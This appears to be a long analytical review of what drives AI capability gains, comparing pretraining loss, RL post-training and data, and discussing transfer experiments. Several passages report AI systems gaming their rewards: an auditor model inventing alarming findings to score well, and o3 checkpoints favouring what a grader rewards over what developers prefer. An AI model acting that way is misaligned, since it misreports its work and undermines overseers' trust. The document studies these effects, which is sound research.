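The clearest evidence for the importance of post-training is a comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are practically the same, at 0.904 and 0.902, which means that o3's base model could store the test code in about 0.2% fewer bits than GPT-4o's. Yet on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, a gap of 22 points. On the public ECI, the gap is about 18 points, with scores of 128.8 and 147.1 in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

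GPT-4.5 offers a rough way to check how much of that gap the small difference in loss could explain. It was a much larger model than its predecessors and did not use the long chains of working that o1 and o3 produce. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points more. At that rate, the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be worth less than one point. About 21 of the 22 points would then have come from something that the loss does not capture. (The rate rests on a single pair of models whose post-training also differed, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.)

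Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain. Kaplan argues more generally that large-scale RL raised capability a great deal with almost no change in loss. He gives the example that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores rising by 10.5 points while loss stays at 0.279.

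These comparisons reflect both RL and the far greater amount of computing that o1 and o3 use when they answer. Part of what the models learned through RL was how to use that computing. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it cannot measure an ability that appears only when a model works through a problem over thousands of tokens.

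The longer comparison shows the same pattern. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI of OpenAI's models rose from about 126 to about 153 in Epoch AI's table. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

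This supports the claim in Newport's 2025 essay that post-training supplied nearly all of that year's progress, at least for OpenAI. It supports less strongly the essay's claim that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 had both a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, so a larger pretraining effort still produced a better model. But GPT-4.5 was a poor bargain, because OpenAI charged 15 times as much per output token for it as for GPT-4o, and o3 gained more than twice as many points without a better base model. That fits Karpathy's explanation that RL offered more capability for the money.

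These comparisons also don't show whether the gains were narrow. The loss would be flat whether a 22-point gain reflected a general improvement in reasoning or a large improvement in the kinds of task that OpenAI trained on.

### Why the loss fell in 2026

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3. By GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss had dropped to 0.761, which means the same code could be stored in about 16% fewer bits than with GPT-4o. Post-training cannot have directly produced this drop.

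Steady growth in compute would not by itself make the decline in loss accelerate. Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, when a developer splits compute well between model size and training data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor (the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data). If the floor for OpenAI's test code were 0.5, a tenfold increase from GPT-4o's level would lower the loss by about 0.14, and the next tenfold increase by only about 0.09. For the decline to accelerate, compute must therefore grow faster than before or something else must improve.

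However, nobody knows the floor, and the compute estimate depends heavily on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this uncertainty among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Going from GPT-4o's loss to Astra's with unchanged methods would take about five times the compute if the floor were 0.3, about 12 times if it were 0.5, and about 35 times if it were 0.6. The exponents used for these figures come from experiments on general text, and code may behave differently. Still, the figures show that the recorded drop could represent anything from an ordinary scale-up to a very large one.

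More direct evidence is available for Anthropic, and it points to better methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's explanation that progress in algorithms has been the dominant source of growth in capability. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training text. The total for a single training run does not include that compute.

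This statement counts against Greenblatt's guess that Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations, unless Mythos Preview is an exception to that "most". It also weakens the simplest version of the scale explanation. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 between early 2025 and late 2026, and much of that fall apparently did not need record-breaking training runs. Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it is urging lawmakers to lower the compute thresholds in their rules. But McCandlish and Kaplan can see the company's records, while outsiders had only been guessing.

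*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for OpenAI's curve. It suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, the company then had a backlog of improvements and spare computing power to apply them. The five or six months between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for a very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

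The account fits the timing well. It also explains why OpenAI's curve has a long flat stretch and a sharp bend, while Anthropic's has a shorter flat stretch and a gentler bend. If it is right, the disappointing pretraining results behind the 2024 news reports came at least partly from problems inside one company, and the steep fall in loss afterwards was partly that company catching up.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the recent faster decline is a catch-up or a lasting acceleration. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would get there in two and a half to four months at METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year. The average decline from GPT-4 to Astra, which includes both the flat years and the catch-up, was about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the same drop would take roughly nine to fifteen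 months. The internal model's loss shows no sign yet of a return to the slower rate, but a single model is limited evidence.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss would not show which abilities the model will have at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

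### Doubts about OpenAI's measurements

Mowshowitz relays a concern that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and o200k for GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 on the old tokens would show about 0.96 on the new ones without being any worse. In that case, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale, which would be a real improvement over GPT-4 that the record doesn't show.

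That makes the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o less certain. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is more reliable because both came after the change. A correction of this size would be too small to remove the fall in 2026.

The size and content of the test set raise further doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. A small set is less of a problem for comparing models than for judging any one of them. If the sample contains unusually easy code, every model's loss will be misleadingly low, and much of that error disappears when we subtract one loss from another. But the code could still be unrepresentative in a way that favours the newer models.

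Ord has also suggested such a bias, because developers have emphasized code more in recent training and a test made of code would therefore exaggerate how much their models have improved at prediction in general. Ivanov provides a partial reply from 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose base models anyone can test. He measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokenizers. Across these models the three measures correlated strongly, so models that predicted code better also tended to predict other text better. Using one measure instead of another made little difference to his main result.

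The reply may not hold for OpenAI, which could have changed its training mixture in 2026 in a way that the makers of open-weight models did not. Anthropic's curve is the best evidence that the improvement is not confined to OpenAI's code, because it comes from different text and also appears to steepen, though only modestly. OpenAI could test Ord's suggestion by publishing losses for the same 13 models on prose. Raschka would like to see the existing losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

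### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If base models suddenly started improving several times faster, capability indices for finished models should presumably have accelerated too. METR finds no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI).

OpenAI's AECI scores show a similar pattern. Between GPT-4o and o3, released about 11 months apart, the score rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. Over the next 19 months it rose by 27 points, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The scores rose more slowly in the period when OpenAI's base models improved much more. The rough conversion from loss to points based on GPT-4.5 would give a gain of about 50 points from the lower loss alone, so it does not hold across the whole record.

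Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered in a research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict a token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so the indices reflect both kinds of progress. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in one respect during 2024 and 2025 and more in the other during 2026, the loss trend would bend while the indices kept rising steadily.

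In an invented example, better use of tokens adds 14 points a year to the index until the end of 2025, and better base models add 2. In 2026 the contributions change to 6 and 10, so the index still rises by 16 points a year. This explanation requires gains from reasoning to have slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up. That is a somewhat convenient coincidence, though it might happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from reasoning to pretraining. The explanation could be tested by giving all models the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, the index should then bend in 2026 along with the loss.

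METR presents the note as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. There are at least two other possible explanations for the missing break. Part of the fall in loss may be specific to code, as Ord suspects, in which case a broad index would not fully capture it. Or the ECI scale, whose units are arbitrary, may compress recent progress, so that a point at 170 represents a bigger improvement than a point at 130. The missing break is mild evidence against a sevenfold acceleration in anything more general.

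The ECI did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI dates a 90% increase in the index's growth rate to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and connects it with reasoning models and the turn to RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, since extended) breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later speed-up was also an effect of large-scale RL.

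The loss records fit that interpretation better for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's scores accelerated without any contribution from its base models, as one would expect if RL was responsible. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its base models were improving during the same months in which its scores sped up. RL may still have been the main cause, but Anthropic's loss curve does not separate the effect of RL from that of better base models.

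### What the records imply for each period

Between 2022 and early 2023, loss fell as the older kind of scaling increased. GPT-4 was much larger than GPT-3.5 by the usual estimates, and its loss was about 0.08 lower, the biggest drop in OpenAI's record before 2026. Scale can readily explain this drop.

From GPT-4 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's gains came mostly from what it did after pretraining. The tokenizer change could hide some improvement in 2024, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's base models improved until mid-2024, stayed level for three versions of Sonnet, and then improved again. The claim that pretraining had stalled therefore fairly describes OpenAI for about two and a half years and Anthropic for less than a year.

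Both stages contributed in 2026, and Ivanov's study gives the best available estimate of their shares. It covers 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, and it explained 90% of the variation. At equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The leading open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (between 35% and 75%) occurred without any improvement in loss.

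That half includes RL, other post-training and longer answers, whether or not they targeted particular tasks. The other half is correlated with better base models, but a correlation across 19 models cannot prove that lower loss caused it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Anthropic's models seem to show a similar pattern. Its internal model of August 2026 and Fable 5.2 have practically the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. The internal model of November scores 10.5 points higher than the August one, so roughly a third of that gain would have been possible without a better base model. Each score is uncertain enough that this fraction could easily be much higher or lower.

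Base models improved substantially in 2026, so targeted post-training does not explain all recent progress. But forecasters cannot calculate g, the part of a benchmark gain that all tasks of similar difficulty share, from the loss records, because gains from RL may transfer widely and a lower loss may partly reflect pretraining on text that resembles the test. To find out how far a gain extends, researchers need experiments in which they control the training.

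## Experiments that vary how much task training a model gets

Researchers can take existing models and vary only how much training they get on a particular kind of task. If newer models lose their lead when every model gets the same task training, the lead probably came from that kind of training. Researchers can also train a model on one kind of task and test it on others to measure how well the training transfers.

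### Equal preparation for every model

Newer base models often score higher than older ones that used the same amount of pretraining compute. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked whether this was because the newer models had received more training for the tests. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematics problems that take several steps.

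They split the models at November 2023 because developers began at about that time to describe pretraining practices that amount to training on the test task. Some had added instruction examples to the pretraining text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had chosen their data mixtures by comparing benchmark results. Moving the dividing date by a few months made no important difference.

The comparison uses this formula:

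A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options. The "max" keeps the predicted score at the guessing level until log C reaches c, after which accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

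On MMLU, θ was 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. Suppose that α is 0.15 per tenfold increase in compute and that scores begin to rise at 10²² operations (both numbers are invented). An older model trained with 10²³ operations would score 0.40, and a newer one trained with the same compute would score 0.473. The older model would need about three times the compute to catch up, so someone comparing the scores would conclude that developers had become three times as efficient.

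Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared. Older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, while newer ones improved little, as would be expected if they had already been trained on similar material.

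| Test | θ before equal fine-tuning | θ after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| GSM8K | 0.191 | 0.005 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 0.114 | 0.009 |

The last two rows come from a further experiment on the answer format. ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had almost no advantage in that format, with a θ of 0.001 on ARC and 0.012 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the advantage rose to more than 11 points. On MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.008 when the researchers switched to the cloze format. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily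 know more. Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain an advantage that depends so heavily on the format.

The team also produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. This created gaps of 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the real gaps between old and new models. Giving all the copies more of the same training then reduced both gaps to 0.006.

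This is strong evidence that targeted training caused most of the apparent gain in efficiency on these tests. Scale still mattered, because models with more pretraining compute kept their lead after equal fine-tuning. The formula then explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, and including the date added almost nothing. The newer models also had a practical advantage. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion at similar pretraining compute, and the smaller model needs much less compute to run.

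### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some benchmark scores stay at the level of random guessing as models grow and then rise quickly, a pattern researchers call emergence. This makes forecasting difficult because the scores of small models don't indicate how well larger ones will do.

Part of this suddenness came from a lack of task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on only the older models at several stages of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²¹, and after 64,000 at 5.6 × 10²⁰, a reduction of about 23-fold. Accuracy also followed pretraining compute more regularly. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 examples.

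The smaller models may already have had some of the relevant knowledge but been unable to express it in the required format. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained under a score that gives credit for putting a fairly high probability on the right option. This counts against the earlier explanation that the rise appears because accuracy gives no such credit.

A forecaster could therefore learn more about a large model by fine-tuning several small models on the task and extrapolating from their scores. The method needs suitable training data, and it predicts what the large model would score after training for the task, so it gives the wrong forecast if nobody intends to train the model that way.

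### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The models in this experiment are now old. The main analysis covers base models without RL, although results were similar for 36 instruction and chat models and on five harder benchmarks. The tests have changed too. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes evaluation as shifting towards usefulness at real work, so familiarity with multiple-choice questions probably explains less of today's progress.

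Repeating the experiment on the leading models would be difficult. In the paper's first version, from July 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted that preparing models equally requires a lot of computing and that evaluators would struggle to correct for training on proprietary task data. Outsiders do not have the RL environments that the leading developers use, and they cannot give one developer's base model the same RL that another developer's model received.

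A narrower experiment shows that task training still changes rankings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, as an auditor that questions another model to uncover hidden behaviour, which the researchers had planted through instructions. After training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well in a different harness and on harder targets, whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning.

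The two scores don't show that Haiku has overtaken Opus in general ability. Opus did not get the same RL, so this is only half of the equal-training experiment. Equal RL might restore Opus's lead or even widen it, since the same RL may help a stronger model more. The fine-tuning finding that weaker and less prepared models catch up may therefore not hold for RL.

### A worked case of transfer: Corecraft

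*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested for transfer with a simulated customer-support desk at a fictional seller of computer parts. The simulation has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for searching or changing them. In a typical task, the model has to find a customer's order, discover that two components are incompatible, recommend a replacement and work out the new price.

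The researchers randomly set aside 150 tasks for testing and used 1,000 for training. They trained GLM 4.6, a mixture-of-experts model that has 357 billion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The model made 16 attempts at each training task. A second language model checked each final reply against a list of criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts that scored above the average for their group of 16, and less likely to produce those that scored below it.

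After a single pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.76% of the held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. That put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and nearly level with GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting (36.86%). It also improved on three outside benchmarks: BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly; τ²-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service in a shop; and Toolathlon, which consists of long tasks across 32 software applications.

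| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain divided by Corecraft gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.39 | 1.00 | 15% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 0.60 | 8% |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 24% |

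The paper's abstract reports gains of 7.4, 6.8 and 4.5 points, which average 6.2 points, or 55% of the inside gain. Including the 2.0-point gain on BFCL Simple lowers that share to 45%. These percentages are not enough to conclude that about half of any benchmark gain would extend to untrained tasks.

The ratio cannot support that reading, partly because a point means different things on different benchmarks. The model gained half of the nine points available on BFCL Parallel, but fewer than seven of the 81 available on Toolathlon. BFCL Parallel therefore shows less transfer than Toolathlon when measured in points, but six times as much when measured by the share of failures removed.

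The ratio also depends on which outside benchmarks the researchers chose. All four involve using software tools, and τ²-Bench Retail is also close to the training task in subject. Toolathlon is the most informative because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The ratio might have been much lower on essays, medical diagnosis or mathematical proofs, and scores might even have fallen.

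Part of the Toolathlon gain may have come from persistence. After training, the model averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, and solved 17.6% of the tasks on all three runs, up from 9.3%. Searching more thoroughly would help generally in work with many steps, but it might do little for tasks where the hard part is having the right idea. Mehta and colleagues report the largest gains in categories structured like Corecraft's work, but their breakdown by category lists only the trained model's scores, so readers cannot check the size of each gain.

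The experiment had no comparison model that received the same amount of RL on simpler or less realistic tasks, so the outside gains might have come from almost any additional practice with tools. The authors list such comparisons as future work. They work for Surge AI, which makes the environment and has an interest in showing that it teaches general skills. Chance also affects the results, because with 150 tasks and one attempt at each, a pass rate near 30% has a standard error of almost four points. If the true inside gain were 8 points, the Toolathlon ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.60.

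The inside gain may also include skill at satisfying the judge. Rosu and Wang saw an extreme case in their first two attempts to train an auditor. The model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established, because those replies earned high rewards. They had to change the reward and add targets with nothing to find. Corecraft's criteria are more specific, which makes them harder to exploit. But if some of the 11.39 points came from exploiting them, the ratio would understate how much of the real skill transferred.

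A modest amount of RL in one realistic setting can probably improve how well a large model uses unfamiliar tools. This counts against the view that RL improves only the tasks used in training.

### Where transfer is strong and where it is weak

Simpler settings make it easier to see what transfers. In one text game in *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), a model plays repeated rounds of guessing a hidden number between 1 and 1,000. The answer is always 137 or 793, but the model isn't told this. A sensible player starts by halving the range with each guess, which took nine turns in the paper's illustration, then notices that the same answers recur and tries those first. *LatentGym* found that training on whole sequences of such games helped models find new kinds of hidden patterns, and find patterns in games they had not trained on. Since the answers and rules had changed,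 the models must have learned something more general, such as looking for what related tasks have in common.

To find out which skill had improved, the researchers let one model play the early games and another take over with the full history. An improvement in the late results reflects better information gathering if only the first player changed, and better use of the information if only the second did. Training improved both skills, in proportions that depended on the game. Giving the model less feedback after each game during training produced more robust transfer, perhaps because richer feedback encourages the model to rely on information it won't have later.

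The same work includes evidence of weak transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to adapt even when the hidden pattern was simple. In some cases they did not look for a pattern, and in others they recognised it but did not act on it reliably. Their earlier training had not dependably produced the habit of looking for such patterns and acting on them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not control that training.

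The same method can also give different results on different models. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved behavior on a broad range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models and their own training environments. The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in fields left out of training, but were much weaker for two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

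Reasoning models get so much RL on mathematics and code that, for the leading models, the most relevant question is how this training affects other kinds of work. One line of research looks at motives. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of an RL run and taught each that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers preferred another. The later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect.

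These experiments show that RL can have a side effect in one model and apparently not in another. However, the Olmo result comes from one person's course project, and the two RL programmes probably differed in length and variety as well as in starting model. The experiments also measure a change in motive, so they do not show whether practice at mathematics makes a model better at law or history.

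### Why varied training may favour general strategies

RL has side effects because of how it selects among a model's attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some problems. It checks its working in 40 of them and succeeds in 24 of those, but it succeeds in only 18 of the 60 attempts without checking. If the developer then trains the model to imitate its 42 successful attempts, checking will become more common, because it occurs in 57% of those attempts (24 of 42), compared with 40% of all attempts. This happens even though the reward depends only on the answers, because attempts with checking succeed more often.

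Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes this process. In its simplest form it is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the reward for an attempt, z is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 if not, Cov is the covariance between the two, and w̄ is the average reward. In the example, the covariance is 0.24 − 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.072. Dividing by the average reward of 0.42 gives 0.17, which is the rise from 40% to 57%. Real RL usually changes the model in much smaller steps. In the paper's experiments, its version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. The equation applies equally to useful traits and to harmful or pointless ones that happen to accompany success.

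Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments over those that work in only one.

For example, suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that earns rewards in it. A model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a habit specific to one environment than a general strategy. If all 20 rounds take place in that environment, both weights double 20 times, and the specific habit stays 1,000 times more likely. If the rounds are divided equally among four environments, each with its own specific habit, the weight of each habit doubles only five times,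 while that of the general strategy doubles 20 times. The general strategy ends up about 33 times more likely than any of the habits. This result requires the general strategy to earn as much reward as the specific habit in every environment, which it often doesn't in practice.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy mathematical model to describe the trade-off. The less likely a model is to use a general strategy at first, the more varied the training has to be for that strategy to win. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the general strategy winning and losing is approximately a straight line.

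This is a reason to expect broad RL programmes to transfer better than narrow ones. But the general strategy at issue in both works is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. Unlike planning and checking, which help with almost any work, reward-seeking helps wherever the result is graded, including on new benchmarks, but may be useless or harmful when nobody can judge the result properly. A forecaster who saw scores rise across many unrelated tests could therefore overestimate how much ordinary work had improved, even if developers had never trained on any of those tests.

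### Dividing efficiency gains between methods, data and scale

The experiments so far test the effect of extra task training. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of the longer-term progress came from more compute and how much from better ways of using it. They usually define algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth that remains after they have counted the inputs.

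A common model multiplies the two contributions:

capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

If efficiency doubles, a developer should get the same result with half the compute, whether the model is small or large. A widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) is that pretraining efficiency increased 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer architecture of 2017. When the researchers tested the improvements together, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain, because the improvements overlapped.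 Including estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of about 352-fold. Switching to the Chinchilla balance between parameters and data adds another 3.7-fold, and the improvements that help equally at every scale add about 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two account for 88% of the total.

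If this is right, gains cannot be credited to efficiency and scale separately, because the largest improvements in method help only with a lot of compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

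The weak point is extrapolating the trend from models with at most 29 million parameters across several more orders of magnitude of compute. When the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. Better tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

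### The part that comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite Patel and Han's September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which emphasizes its role, and a large 2024 comparison of data sets. In that comparison, a new, carefully selected data set gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web data sets were within a factor of three of each other.

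These figures are too small for data to be the main cause of the gains up to 2023, because a tenfold gain is less than a quarter of a 22,000-fold one on a logarithmic scale. Data is more plausible as the main cause in recent years. Switching from LSTMs to transformers and correcting the balance of parameters and data were one-time improvements, so much of what developers can still improve is the training text.

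Whether better data supports the scale account or the targeted-training account depends on how the data was improved. Removing duplicated or garbled pages could help with every task, while adding text that resembles exam questions helps with exams. The usual definition of algorithmic progress counts both. It would also have counted the advantage that newer base models had on MMLU and GSM8K, which disappeared once older models were also trained for the tasks. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have been the dominant source of growth in capability does not show how general that growth was, because "algorithms" can include the choice of training material.

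Estimates of the gains from RL also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models use more compute for each answer. If the benchmarks behind that estimate resemble the RL tasks, the equivalent increase in compute would be smaller for work unlike those tasks.

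### From small and open models to the leading ones

The best-controlled experiments use small or old models, but people want forecasts about the latest large ones. Some of the mechanisms should carry over, because at any size a model can become familiar with a test format and RL strengthens whatever correlates with reward. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. An efficiency gain of 7.9-fold at one scale became several hundredfold at another in Gundlach's extrapolation, and the beneficial-trait results differed greatly even among small open models.

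A leading model may gain less from one more training environment than GLM 4.6 gained from Corecraft, because its developer has probably already taught it general skills such as searching thoroughly and checking its work. But the leading developers also train on far more kinds of task, which should favour general strategies if the theory is correct. A ratio measured in one environment on one model does not show which effect is larger.

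Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot tell which benchmarks are outside a leading model's training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), by contrast, lists 147 RL training environments with about 2.2 million tasks in eight sectors. Software and IT has 48 of the environments, while industry and infrastructure has four, with 199 tasks between them. Science and education has 85% of the tasks but only 15% of the environments. The trainers choose an environment first and then a task within it, so that the sectors with the most tasks do not dominate. They also shift training towards the environments where the model's performance is changing fastest.

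With such a list, a reader can at least tell that a new software benchmark is close to the training and that a test of factory planning is further away. For the leading models, readers can only guess. Their developers could replace the guess with a measurement. They would repeat a training run without one whole sector, give its time to the others, and test the model on the omitted sector. The difference between this run and the full run would show how much the sector's own training added, and this run's improvement over the model before RL would show how much came from everything else.

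## What the correlations between benchmark scores show

Outsiders can compare leading models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, though they cannot rerun a model's training with one sector left out. Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

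If a single ability produces the correlations between benchmark scores, then g, the shared part of a benchmark gain, is large. But scores would also rise together if developers trained many separate skills during the same years.

### How the ECI reduces many scores to one

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single ability. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

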